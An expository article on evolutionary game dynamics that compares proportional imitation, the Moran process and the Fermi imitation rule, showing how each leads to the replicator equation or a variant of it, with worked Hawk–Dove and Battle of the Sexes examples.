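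The own-dissatisfaction rule also has an advantage, since players can use it without seeing other people's payoffs. In an interpretation that Schlag attributes to Binmore, Gale and Samuelson, each round a player draws an aspiration level at random from the range of possible payoffs, and copies whomever she observes if her own payoff falls short of it. Cabrales had earlier justified proportional imitation by supposing that the cost of switching varies randomly, with all costs up to some maximum equally likely. The chance that a gain exceeds the cost is then proportional to the gain.

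The strength of the argument depends mainly on the demand that a rule never do harm in any bandit. Someone who knows a little about her situation might reasonably accept a loss in unlikely cases in return for gains in likely ones. For example, if luck adds the same random amount to every action's payoff, "imitate if better" does no harm. Schlag accepts that people with more knowledge or a better memory could do better, and regards proportional imitation as a benchmark for them.

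The argument also depends on payoffs being random. If players could see the expected payoff of their own action and of the one they observe, the best rule would be "imitate if better". The textbook derivation assumes that players do compare the expected payoffs u_i and u_j, so Schlag's result, which supports proportional imitation for players who see only individual outcomes, does not justify using that rule there.

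Some evidence suggests that such rules could survive in competition with others. Bjoernerstedt and Schlag let the rules themselves spread according to their success, and found that strictly improving rules are neutrally stable in any two-action bandit, meaning that no rare alternative does better once such a rule is established.

The link to the replicator equation is weaker when people observe more than one other person. In *Which one should I imitate?* (Schlag, 1996), each person sees two others before choosing, and the selected rule is a variant of proportional imitation. The population then follows an aggregate monotone dynamic, which is the replicator equation with a speed that can vary with the state of the population.

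### From bandits to games

Schlag first developed the theory for games, in an earlier paper of the same title (1994). There are two populations, such as buyers and sellers, and each player meets a random member of the other population. She learns her own payoff and later observes the strategy and payoff of someone in her own population. She need not know that she is playing a game. The shares of the opponents' strategies are fixed during each round, so each of her strategies is a lottery, as in a bandit problem. The same rules are therefore improving.

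"Imitate if better" fails here too, because payoffs vary randomly with the opponent a player meets. Suppose strategy A pays 6 against one type of opponent and 0 against the other, while strategy B pays 2 and 1. If 40 per cent of opponents are of the first type, A averages 2.4 and B only 1.4. But an A-player has a 60 per cent chance of earning 0, which is less than any B-player earns. A B-player who observes an A-player has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing a higher payoff, so the population moves towards B.

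The result for games covers only one round at a time. Schlag assumes that players ignore the possibility that others will also change. He defends this by supposing that few players receive new information in any round, so a player who does is probably the only one to adjust. Many small improvements can still lower everyone's payoff. For example, Hawks can spread among Doves until everyone earns less than in a population of only Doves. This cannot happen in a bandit, because an action's average payoff does not depend on how many people use it. "Improving" in a game therefore means choosing a better reply to the present population, which does not guarantee higher payoffs later.

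If every player uses one of the best rules and observes others at random, a large population approximately follows

x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) + x_i(t)·(u_i − ū)/D,

with D the range of possible payoffs. This is a version of the replicator equation in discrete time, because everyone revises at once. Schlag proves that the approximation holds over any fixed number of rounds if the population is large enough. Random observation is necessary for this step, although a rule can be improving without it, for example when people on a circle observe only their neighbours.

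### Judging a strategy by a single game

*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) derives the replicator equation without assuming that players compare payoffs averaged over many games, as the usual continuous-time derivation does. In this model, two randomly chosen players each play one game, usually against different opponents. If the second player earned more, the first copies her strategy with probability equal to their payoff difference divided by the largest possible payoff difference between players with different strategies.

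That largest difference is 4 in the Hawk–Dove example, between a Hawk who earns 1 and a Dove who earns 5. With 10 per cent Hawks, a Hawk earns 6 in nine games out of ten and 1 in the remaining one. A Dove earns 5 in nine games out of ten and otherwise 4. The copying probabilities are

Dove copies Hawk: 0.9 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1)/4 = 0.2475

Hawk copies Dove: 0.1 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 4)/4 = 0.0975.

Some Hawks now become Doves after an unlucky game, even though Hawks earn more on average. But the probability per meeting that a Dove becomes a Hawk also rises, from 0.15 to 0.2475, which exactly offsets these mistakes. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore still 0.15, which is the difference in expected payoffs, 0.6, divided by 4.

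This works because the rule is linear. For any two outcomes, the copying probability in one direction minus that in the other is proportional to the difference in payoffs, so its average over all outcomes is proportional to the difference in average payoffs. With a nonlinear rule, such as the Fermi rule, the average copying probability generally differs from the copying probability at the average payoffs, so using payoffs from single games can give a different equation than using average payoffs.

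Fontanari extends the result to games with more than two players, where a player's payoff depends on the make-up of the whole group. He also points out a voting game in which both strategies always have the same average payoff. Players who compared averages would never copy anyone in this game, but players who compare single outcomes keep switching because those outcomes still differ.

Fontanari calls his proof "admittedly non-rigorous", because it simply replaces probabilities with population shares when the population becomes infinite. In papers from the 1990s, Schlag had already proved a discrete-time version for players who compare single outcomes and copy only those who earned more. Fontanari adds a short derivation in continuous time and extends the result to larger groups.

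### Recent extensions and uses

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, extend the single-game derivation to two populations of different sizes. N citizens choose whether to commit a crime, and M inspectors choose whether to inspect. In each step one citizen and one inspector may copy a more successful member of their own group. Let x be the share of citizens who commit crimes and y the share of inspectors who inspect. A crime brings a gain g and, if detected, a penalty p. An inspection costs h and brings a reward r if it uncovers a crime. The equations are

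dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − p·y)/D

dy/dt = (N/M)·y(1 − y)(r·x − h)/D,

where D is the largest possible gain from switching in either population. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, the inspectors' shares change ten times as fast as they would in a population as large as the citizens'. Rescaling time cannot remove the factor N/M, because it appears in only one equation. It leaves the mixed rest point at x = h/r and y = g/p but alters the loops in which the shares move around it. The factor comes from the assumption that one member of each group revises per step, which gives each inspector ten times as many chances as each citizen. If everyone had equally frequent chances, it would disappear.

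*When Less is More* (2025) applies the same copying rule to a game of deception between senders and receivers, also with payoffs from single games.

Changing the payoffs can have more drastic effects than changing the copying rule. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* keeps the replicator equation but weights the entries in the payoff table by the logarithms of the opponents' shares. The logarithm of a share below 1 is negative, so larger entries produce a lower score, and a strategy that is strictly dominated in the table can win. Linear copying therefore guarantees the form of the equation, but the outcome also depends on how players measure success.

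Most recent papers use proportional imitation only to justify the replicator equation. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) is unusually careful about how much depends on the rule. Some of its results hold whenever strategies with higher payoffs grow faster, but it establishes its long-run results only for the replicator equation and warns that they may not extend to other rules. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) describes the equation as an approximation of "the Moran process with imitation", but the update step it gives is proportional imitation.

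## What does the Moran process give instead?

The Moran process gives the replicator equation divided by the population's average fitness. In a single population, the division affects only how fast the strategies' shares change. When two populations interact, it can turn endless cycles into a stable mixture.

Patrick Moran proposed the process in 1958 as a model of genes in a population of constant size, where each type had a fixed fitness. Claussen (2008) recounts in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* that Nowak, Taylor, Fudenberg and Sasaki later made fitness depend on a game, and so on the strategies others play.

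### From three steps to an equation

Traulsen and colleagues break each round of the process into three steps:

1. Selection: one individual becomes the parent, with probability proportional to its fitness.
2. Reproduction: the parent has one identical offspring.
3. Replacement: the offspring takes the place of a random individual.

The fitness of an i-player is

f_i = 1 − s + s·u_i,

where s is the selection intensity. At s = 0 the game has no effect and everyone has fitness 1. At s = 1 fitness equals payoff. The average fitness is f̄ = 1 − s + s·ū.

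With two strategies, the number of 1-players rises if the parent is a 1-player and the offspring replaces a 2-player. The probabilities of a rise and a fall are therefore

T⁺ = (x·f_1/f̄)·(1 − x)

T⁻ = ((1 − x)·f_2/f̄)·x.

Their difference is the mean value equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_1 − f_2)/f̄ = s·x(1 − x)(u_1 − u_2)/(1 − s + s·ū).

This is the adjusted replicator equation. The baseline 1 − s cancels in the difference between the two fitnesses but remains in the denominator.

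In the Hawk–Dove example with 10 per cent Hawks and s = 1, a Hawk has fitness 5.5, a Dove 4.9 and the average individual 4.96. This gives T⁺ = 0.0998 and T⁻ = 0.0889, so the share of Hawks rises at 0.0109 per unit of time. The replicator equation gives 0.054, which is 4.96 times as large.

### A birth and a death as an act of copying

Szabó and Fáth count the Moran process as a kind of imitation. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (Morandotti and Orlando, 2025) describes it similarly, with one agent reproducing its strategy while a random agent "abandons" its own.

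Read this way, each death is a chance to revise. There are N rounds in a unit of time, so each player gets one chance on average, as under the other rules. She then copies someone from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness:

w(i→j) = x_j·f_j/f̄.

This is a rather odd description of how people behave, because the player takes no account of her own payoff except as a tiny part of the average. At 10 per cent Hawks, a Hawk with a chance to revise becomes a Dove with probability 0.89, even though Hawks earn more, because there are so many Doves to copy. A Dove with the same chance becomes a Hawk with probability only 0.11. The share of Hawks still grows because nine times as many Doves as Hawks are revising.

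Unlike linear pairwise comparison, the rule also requires a player to know how well everybody is doing.

The rates also show why the Moran process does not give the exact replicator equation. Subtracting w(j→i)/x_i from w(i→j)/x_j gives k(u_j − u_i), where k = s/(1 − s + s·ū). This k is the same for every pair of strategies, but it changes with the state of the population, and the replicator equation requires a constant k.

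### Why adding a constant to every payoff matters

Suppose every payoff in the Hawk–Dove table goes up by 10. At 10 per cent Hawks, a Hawk now earns 15.5 and a Dove 14.9. The difference is still 0.6, so proportional imitation is unchanged. But the average payoff is now 14.96, so the Moran process slows from 0.0109 to 0.054/14.96 = 0.0036.

The Moran process depends on ratios of fitness. Before the change, a Hawk was 12 per cent more likely than a Dove to become the parent, and afterwards it was only 4 per cent more likely. The share of Hawks takes about 10.4 units of time to rise from 10 to 20 per cent with the original table and about 32 with the new one, compared with 2.1 under the replicator equation.

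Doubling every payoff doesn't change the Moran process with s = 1, because the payoff ratios stay the same, but it makes proportional imitation with a fixed k twice as fast.

In biology the added constant has a meaning: it represents offspring that an animal would have whatever happened in the game. The selection intensity expresses the same thing. Dividing the top and bottom of the adjusted equation by s gives

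dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u_1 − u_2)/(Γ + ū), with Γ = (1 − s)/s.

Adding 10 to every payoff at s = 1 therefore has exactly the same effect as keeping the payoffs and lowering s to 1/11. A speed calculated from a Moran model is hard to interpret unless we know both s and the constant added to the payoffs.

Adding a constant to the payoffs is sometimes necessary, because a negative fitness would give a negative probability. In the original Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 8, two Hawks get −3 each, so the process works for every mixture only if s is below 1/4. Adding 4 to the payoffs removed this restriction. Adding 14 would also have removed it, but the speed would have been different.

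### One population: the same paths at a different speed

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, extend the derivation to any number of strategies. Without mutation it gives

dx_i/dt = s·x_i(u_i − ū)/(1 − s + s·ū).

At any state, the denominator is the same for all strategies. Dividing every component of the motion by the same positive number changes its speed but not its direction, so the population follows the same path and has the same rest points as under the replicator equation. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, the shares still move in closed loops.

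The change in speed depends on the mix of strategies, however. With s = 1, the Hawk–Dove population moves at 1/4.96 of the replicator speed when 10 per cent are Hawks. At 90 per cent Hawks, the average payoff is only 1.76, so the population moves at 1/1.76 of the replicator speed, and the share of Hawks falls at 0.133 instead of 0.234.

Traulsen and colleagues showed the effect in simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma with 200 players, 10 per cent of them defectors at the start, and s = 0.9. A defector earned 0.5 against another defector and 1.5 against a cooperator, while a cooperator earned 0 against a defector and 1 against another cooperator. Defectors took over much faster under the Moran process than under linear pairwise comparison. In the deterministic equations, defectors reach half the population after about 4.3 units of time under the Moran process and 7.3 under linear pairwise comparison.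 The average payoff falls as defectors spread, so the Moran process speeds up relative to the other rule.

The rest points stay the same only if the denominator divides every term in the equation. Suppose Hawks and Doves also switch strategies spontaneously, each at a rate of 0.01. This adds the term 0.01(1 − 2x), which has no denominator. With s = 1, the population settles at about 27.6 per cent Hawks. Adding 10 to every payoff raises that to 31.3 per cent, because it weakens selection but not spontaneous switching.

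### Two populations: the Battle of the Sexes

When two populations play against each other, each has its own average fitness and therefore its own denominator. If the denominators differ, one population slows down more than the other, and the direction of the combined motion changes.

Under the Moran process, the ratio between the two populations' speeds changes as they evolve. A constant ratio would matter little. When inspectors revised ten times as often as citizens in the inspection game, the loops changed shape but still closed.

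The standard example is Richard Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, a game about who pays for raising the young. (Economists use the same name for an unrelated coordination game.) Males are faithful or philandering. Females are coy, meaning that they insist on a long courtship, or fast. A child is worth 15 to each parent, raising it costs 20 in total, and a long courtship costs each partner 3. Claussen gives the resulting payoffs, with the male's first:

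| | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful male | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Philandering male | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

If most males philander, females do better by being coy. Once most females are coy, males do better by being faithful. Courtship is then a waste of time, so fast females do better, and once they are common, philandering males do better again.

A simpler version, the game of matching pennies, keeps this cycle but uses only payoffs of +1 and −1. The male gets +1 and the female −1 when a faithful male meets a coy female or a philanderer meets a fast female. In the other two pairings, the male gets −1 and the female +1.

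Let x be the share of faithful males and y the share of coy females. The average male payoff is A = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and the average female payoff is −A. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Under these equations, Q = x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) never changes. It is largest, at 1/16, when both shares are one half, and zero when any strategy is missing. A population that starts away from the centre therefore follows a closed orbit around it.

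The adjusted equations are

dx/dt = 2s·x(1 − x)(2y − 1)/(1 − s + s·A)

dy/dt = −2s·y(1 − y)(2x − 1)/(1 − s − s·A).

When s = 0.3, 80 per cent of males are faithful and 70 per cent of females are coy, males earn 0.24 on average and females −0.24, so the average fitness is 0.772 for males and 0.628 for females. The share of faithful males is rising, away from one half, and the share of coy females is falling towards one half. The female share moves about twice as fast as the male share under the replicator equations, and 2.4 times as fast under the adjusted equations, because females have the smaller denominator.

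The same thing happens all the way round the cycle. The sex that is doing worse is always the one moving towards the centre, and the adjusted equations always speed it up relative to the other. Q therefore grows at the rate

dQ/dt = 4s²·Q·A²/((1 − s)² − s²·A²),

which is positive except at moments when one of the shares is exactly one half. The population spirals inward and settles at the even mixture. (The formula assumes s below 1/2, which keeps every fitness positive.)

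Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, explains the contrast more generally. For two interacting populations, the replicator equation preserves the volume of any small cloud of starting points, measured in a suitable way, so no mixture of all the strategies can attract everything around it. The adjusted equation shrinks this volume. In constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, populations following the adjusted equation converge to such a mixed equilibrium from any starting point with all strategies present. But Hofbauer also shows that, with more strategies, the adjusted equation fails to stabilise some of the equilibria that populations circle, at least when baseline fitness is large.

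### Small populations spiral outward

In a finite population, chance pushes the shares away from the centre. If x is equally likely to go up or down by 1/N, the average of x(1 − x) falls by 1/N², so Q tends to fall. Under the Moran process, this outward push opposes the inward spiral.

Traulsen and colleagues simulated both rules with s = 0.3 and equal numbers of males and females, averaging over ten million runs. Under linear pairwise comparison, the population drifted outward at every population size N, although the drift shrank towards zero as N grew. Under the Moran process, it drifted outward below a critical size and inward above it. The critical size was smaller when selection was stronger.

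Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, calculated this drift by averaging over all possible states. Under linear pairwise comparison, Q falls by 1/(18N²) per step, the same as if the game had no effect at all. The Moran process adds an inward push of about s²/(450N) when selection is weak. The two balance at

N_c = 25/s²,

where N counts each sex separately. The critical size is 2,500 at s = 0.1 and 10,000 at s = 0.05. The formula overstates it when selection is stronger. At s = 0.3 it gives 278, but Claussen's fuller expression for the drift, before he simplifies it for small s, gives about 130.

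Claussen also followed single runs of the Moran process at s = 0.5. With 50 of each sex, the population soon reached the edge, where a strategy dies out. With 10,000, it spiralled inward and then stayed near the centre. He ran populations with 100 and 180 of each sex as well, and describes an intermediate range of sizes in which the centre appears neither to attract nor to repel. The transition is therefore gradual, and he notes that one could define the critical size in several ways. Even a large population does not stay near the centre forever. Chance eventually removes some of the strategies, so *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (2007) describes the population's distribution as quasi-stationary.

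Claussen then asked which feature of the Moran process reverses the drift. The process must use the average nonlinearly, as division does. When he replaced the division by the average with a subtraction, the inward push disappeared and the drift was again 1/(18N²). The push also disappeared for every rule in which two players compare payoffs and the net tendency to switch is a smooth function of the difference.

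### Weak selection brings back the replicator equation

The adjusted equation applies when s stays fixed as the population grows. Morandotti and Orlando instead let s shrink towards zero, and prove that the Moran process with any number of strategies then leads to the standard replicator equation, because the average fitness in the denominator, 1 − s + s·ū, approaches 1.

Weak selection also makes the population change slowly, so more rounds have to fit into a unit of time. Let τ be the time between rounds, which was 1/N until now. One round changes a share by order s/N on average, and there are 1/τ rounds per unit of time, so the speed is of order s/(τN). Chance adds a variance of order 1/N² per round, or 1/(τN²) per unit of time. To get the replicator equation, we must keep the speed constant while the variance per unit of time goes to zero.

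Morandotti and Orlando write this as N ~ τ^(−α) and s ~ τ^β, with α + β = 1 and α > 1/2. Selection may therefore weaken as the population grows, but more slowly than 1/N. With α = 2/3, for instance, a population of 10,000 could have s = 0.01 and a million rounds per unit of time, which gives each individual about 100 chances to revise its strategy.

*Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* (Almi, Durastanti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes other scalings and also allows infinitely many strategies. For a fixed s, it obtains a replicator-type equation with a modified right-hand side, as in the derivation above.

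| Selection intensity as N grows | Limiting equation |
|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Adjusted replicator equation |
| Shrinks more slowly than 1/N | Replicator equation |
| Shrinks like 1/N | Replicator equation with random drift |
| Shrinks faster than 1/N | Random drift alone |

Morandotti and Orlando remark that adding a constant to every payoff has no effect on their limiting equation. The constant drops out because it is multiplied by s, which goes to zero, so the remark does not apply to a simulation with s = 0.5.

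The limit can also hide what happens in a finite population. If s = 1/√N, the scaling satisfies their condition, but Claussen's critical size for the Battle of the Sexes is 25N, so the two populations stay below it however large they become. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) also obtains the replicator equation from the Moran process under weak selection, but warns that the two are less strongly related than one might expect.

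### Which equation is the right one?

Maynard Smith discussed the adjusted equation in an appendix to his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, and asked whether it or the standard equation better described evolution. Traulsen and colleagues answer that this is "fully determined by the underlying microscopic processes". That is correct, but it leaves open which process a biologist should assume.

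The equation depends on whether a population reproduces faster when its average payoff is higher. The Moran process has N births per unit of time whatever the payoffs. If instead each individual gives birth at a rate equal to its fitness, and each offspring immediately replaces a random individual, Hawks then replace each Dove at the rate x·f_H, with no division by the average. The result is the standard replicator equation multiplied by s. So birth and death alone do not produce the adjusted equation. It applies when time is measured in generations, or when something other than payoffs, such as the number of vacant nests, limits births.

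For males and females of one species, a fixed number of births seems more natural. Every child has one father and one mother, so the two sexes have the same total number of children. This favours the adjusted equation and its inward spiral.

But both equations assume that offspring copy a single parent, and in a sexual species a son can also carry genes for coyness. In *The "Battle of the Sexes"*, Maynard Smith and Hofbauer modelled the game with two genetic loci, where the fitness of the genotypes at each locus depends on the gene frequencies at the other. They found a stable limit cycle, a loop that nearby paths approach. The population keeps oscillating, as it does under the replicator equation, but the size of the oscillations no longer depends on exactly where the population started.

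## What does the Fermi rule give?

The Fermi rule gives an equation like the replicator equation, but with the payoff difference inside a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a function that flattens out for large values. In a two-strategy game where players compare average payoffs, the tanh changes only how fast the mix of strategies in the population changes. If players instead compare the results of single games, it can also change the mix the population settles on, even when the population is infinite.

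### A formula from physics

Under the Fermi rule, an i-player who meets a j-player copies her with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(u_j − u_i)/K)).

A player copies the other's strategy with probability one half if both earn the same, 0.73 if the other player earns K more, and 0.95 if the other player earns 3K more. The probability of the reverse, the other player copying her, is one minus this. Players therefore quite often copy someone who earns slightly less, but hardly ever someone who earns much less.

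In physics, Fermi's function gives the probability that a particle occupies a state of a given energy. The same function appears in Glauber dynamics, a model of magnets from 1963. In this model, a randomly chosen atom is more likely to reverse its magnetic direction the more the reversal lowers the energy. K is the temperature. In a game, a higher payoff takes the place of a lower energy.

Lawrence Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993) applied this kind of model to players on a lattice. Under his rule, called logit choice, players choose among all their own strategies rather than copying anyone. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, turned the formula into an imitation rule, in which a random player picks one neighbour and copies her strategy with the probability above. They describe K as noise "introduced to permit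 irrational choices". They chose the rule partly because it made the model easier to treat with an approximation they had already used for other lattice systems.

The analogy with magnets has limits. Szabó and Fáth show that logit choice is equivalent to the Glauber dynamics if the game has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as the switching player's payoff. In the long run, the population then follows the same probability distribution as a magnet at temperature K. Copying cannot produce this distribution in a finite population, because a strategy that dies out never comes back.

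### What K measures

K has the same units as the payoffs, so a value such as K = 0.1 means little without the payoff table. In the Hawk–Dove example with 10 per cent Hawks and K = 1, a Dove copies a Hawk it meets with probability 0.646. Doubling every payoff raises this probability to 0.769, as halving K would. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves it unchanged. *Pairwise Comparison and Selection Temperature in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) counts this as an advantage over the Moran process, which cannot handle negative fitness.

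The effect of K also depends on whether players compare total or average payoffs. In Szabó and Tőke's model, players add up their payoffs from five games, four with neighbours and one with themselves, so K = 0.5 corresponds to K = 0.1 for average payoffs. In Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco's *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006), players add up their payoffs against the whole population. The paper uses β = 1/K, called the inverse temperature or selection intensity. With 20 players, β = 0.1 means K = 10 for total payoffs but only about 0.53 for average payoffs, so selection may not be weak even when β is small.

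The Fermi rule can be read as "imitate if better" with imperfect information, where K sets the size of a player's errors. Suppose she copies anyone who seems to earn more than she does, but misjudges the payoff difference by a random amount. If the error has a logistic distribution with scale K (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), she copies with exactly the Fermi probability. The standard deviation of the error is about 1.8K.

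Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, derive the same formula from fitness. They define fitness as f = exp(u/K), which is positive for any payoff, and assume that player i copies player j with probability f_j/(f_i + f_j), which is j's share of their combined fitness. This resembles a Moran process with only two candidates for parent. Claussen's justification is more physical: the game is one of many contributions to reproductive fitness, and the other contributions act like a heat bath.

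K could itself evolve. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025), each player has her own value of 1/K, which the paper calls payoff sensitivity, and passes it on to her offspring. Players compare their current strategy with a randomly chosen alternative and switch with the Fermi probability. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma that start with players who ignore payoffs altogether, sensitivity keeps rising. This gives some reason to study small K as well as large, although players in this model don't find new strategies by copying each other.

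### The equation for the shares

With one chance to revise per unit of time, the individual transition rate is x_j times the copying probability. For two strategies, let Δ = u_1 − u_2. The mean value equation needs the probability that a 2-player copies a 1-player minus the probability of the reverse:

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/K)) − 1/(1 + e^(Δ/K)) = (e^(Δ/K) − 1)/(e^(Δ/K) + 1) = tanh(Δ/2K).

Therefore

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·tanh((u_1 − u_2)/2K).

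With more strategies, each pair contributes a term of this kind:

dx_i/dt = x_i·Σ_j x_j·tanh((u_i − u_j)/2K).

When 10 per cent of the population are Hawks, the payoff difference is 0.6. For K = 1 the share of Hawks rises at 0.09 × tanh(0.3) = 0.026, about half the replicator equation's rate of 0.054. For K = 0.1 it rises at 0.09 × tanh(3) = 0.0896, which is faster than the replicator equation's rate.

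When K is large, tanh(Δ/2K) is close to Δ/2K, and the equation becomes the replicator equation slowed by a factor of 2K. With K = 10, for example, the share of Hawks rises at 0.054/20, or 0.0027. The approximation requires K to be large compared with the payoff differences in the game. At 90 per cent Hawks, Doves earn 2.6 more than Hawks. With K = 1, the share of Hawks would fall at 0.117 under the slowed replicator equation, but it falls at 0.078 under the Fermi rule.

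### Without noise: imitate if better

As K approaches zero, the tanh becomes +1 when strategy 1 earns more and −1 when it earns less. Players then follow "imitate if better", and the size of the payoff difference no longer matters. For any number of strategies,

dx_i/dt = x_i·(share of players earning less than u_i − share earning more).

In the Hawk–Dove example, the share of Hawks, x, changes at rate +x(1 − x) below 25 per cent and −x(1 − x) above it, so the rate jumps from +0.1875 to −0.1875 at this rest point. Starting from 10 per cent Hawks, the population reaches 25 per cent after ln 3, or about 1.1, units of time and stays there, because any deviation is immediately reversed. Under the replicator equation, the payoff difference shrinks near the rest point, so the population approaches it ever more slowly without reaching it.

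The jump is a bigger problem in a coordination game, where the rest point is a tipping point. If the population is exactly there, nobody earns more than anyone else, so nobody switches. But the equation also has solutions that leave the tipping point at any moment, in either direction, so it doesn't determine what happens next. When K is above zero, the right-hand side is smooth and the solution from each starting point is unique.

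The noiseless limit of the Fermi rule differs from "imitate if better" only in that players with equal payoffs still copy each other with probability one half. These switches cancel on average, so they don't affect the equation, but they add randomness in a finite population.

### Is this the replicator equation or not?

Researchers seem to disagree about whether the Fermi rule leads to the replicator equation. Traulsen and colleagues recover the equation from the rule in the 2006 paper, and Hauert and McAvoy also recover it. Fontanari writes that the rule does not lead to the equation because the rule is nonlinear.

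Both statements are correct, but they apply to different cases. The papers that recover the replicator equation do so only for weak selection (large K), with players who compare expected payoffs. Fontanari keeps K fixed and has players compare payoffs from single games.

In a game with two strategies and expected payoffs, the disagreement matters little in practice. The tanh always has the same sign as the payoff difference, so the rest points and tipping points are the same as in the replicator equation, and K changes only the speed.

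### Three or more strategies

With three strategies, the paths can differ too. The replicator equation requires the net tendency to switch to be proportional to the payoff difference, but the tanh breaks this proportionality by flattening large differences more than small ones.

Suppose three strategies earn 1, 2 and 4 and have shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average payoff is 2.2, so the middle strategy earns less than average and shrinks under the replicator equation. Under "imitate if better" it grows, because 40 per cent of players earn less and only 30 per cent earn more. Under the Fermi rule its growth rate is

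0.3 × [0.4·tanh(1/2K) − 0.3·tanh(1/K)],

which is positive when K is below about 0.57 and negative when K is larger.

The rest points are still the same. If strategies with different payoffs are in use, the one with the highest payoff gains from some of the others and loses to none, so the population cannot be at rest. Near a state where all payoffs are equal, the payoff differences are small compared with K, and the equation is again close to a slowed replicator equation. The rule therefore cannot turn a clearly stable rest point into an unstable one, but it can change the path the population takes. In a game with three conventions of unequal value, a population that starts near the border between two basins of attraction may end up with a different convention than it would under the replicator equation.

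Cycles often survive as well. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, exchanging two of the strategies reverses every payoff difference. The mirror image of any path is therefore also a path, travelled in the opposite direction, and this symmetry forces the loops to close. The same happens in the matching-pennies version of the Battle of the Sexes, where the Fermi equations for the shares of faithful males and coy females are

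dx/dt = x(1 − x)·tanh((2y − 1)/K)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)·tanh((2x − 1)/K).

The equations from the Fermi rule keep F(x) + F(y) constant, where F is the function with slope tanh((2x − 1)/K)/(x(1 − x)). An infinite population therefore circles the even mixture and doesn't spiral inward as it would under the Moran process. The loops have a different shape from those of the replicator equation.

### Comparing single games

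So far players have compared expected payoffs. How players arrive at a payoff and how they respond to it are separate parts of an update rule, and Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm's *An Introduction to ABED* (2018), which describes a simulation program, models them separately. Whether players compared average payoffs or payoffs from single games made no difference with a linear rule, but it does with the Fermi rule.

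Suppose each player plays one game against a random opponent, and a Hawk and a Dove who faced different opponents then compare results. There are four possibilities:

| Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | x² |
| 1 | 5 | −4 | x(1 − x) |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | x(1 − x) |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | (1 − x)² |

The net tendency to become a Hawk is now the average of the tanh over these four cases, instead of the tanh of the average difference:

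(1 − x)²·tanh(1/2K) + x(1 − x)·[tanh(1/K) − tanh(2/K)] − x²·tanh(3/2K).

The population is at rest when this expression is zero. For large K, we can replace every tanh by its argument, which gives (1 − 4x)/2K. This is zero at x = 1/4, as before. As K approaches zero, every tanh approaches 1, and the expression becomes (1 − x)² − x² = 1 − 2x, which is zero at x = 1/2. For K = 1, it is approximately 0.462 − 1.127x − 0.241x², which is zero at x = 0.379.

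| K | Rise in Hawks' share at x = 0.1, average payoffs | Rest point, average payoffs | Rest point, single games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.25 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.0134 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.0262 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.0483 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.0896 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Without noise, a Hawk whose last opponent was a Dove wins any comparison with a Dove, because it earned 6, which is more than any Dove earns. A Hawk that last met another Hawk earned 1, which is less than any Dove earns, so it loses. At an even mixture, Hawks therefore win half of these comparisons, even though they earn only 3.5 on average and Doves earn 4.5. Hawks win by 1 or 2 and lose by 3 or 4, but this rule ignores the size of the difference. With K = 1, the rule only partly accounts for it.

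The population settles at a mixture where every Hawk could raise its expected payoff by becoming a Dove, so the mixture is not a Nash equilibrium of the game. The population is infinite, so this result does not come from the chance fluctuations of a small population.

The tipping point of a coordination game also moves. In the earlier example, matching pays 1 on strategy 1 and 2 on strategy 2. If players compare average payoffs, the tipping point is at x = 2/3, where x is the share playing strategy 1. If they compare single games without noise, a player of strategy 1 earns more than a player of strategy 2 with probability x² and less with probability 1 − x. These are equal at x ≈ 0.618, which is the new tipping point. With single games and noise K = 1, it is about 0.65. A population that starts with 64 per cent on strategy 1 therefore moves to strategy 2 under the replicator equation, but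 to strategy 1 under "imitate if better" with single games.

This effect does not occur in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector earns more than a cooperator against either kind of opponent, so in any mixture of cooperators and defectors, a defector is at least as likely as a cooperator to earn more than any given amount. Any rule that makes copying more likely as the payoff difference grows therefore favours defectors, and they take over for every K.

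### Can a higher temperature account for this?

In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) study another effect of random payoffs. In their model each individual has a random number of interactions, so two players with the same strategy can have different payoffs. They find that this weakens selection, much as a higher K would, and derive a simple approximation for the average effect along with corrections to it.

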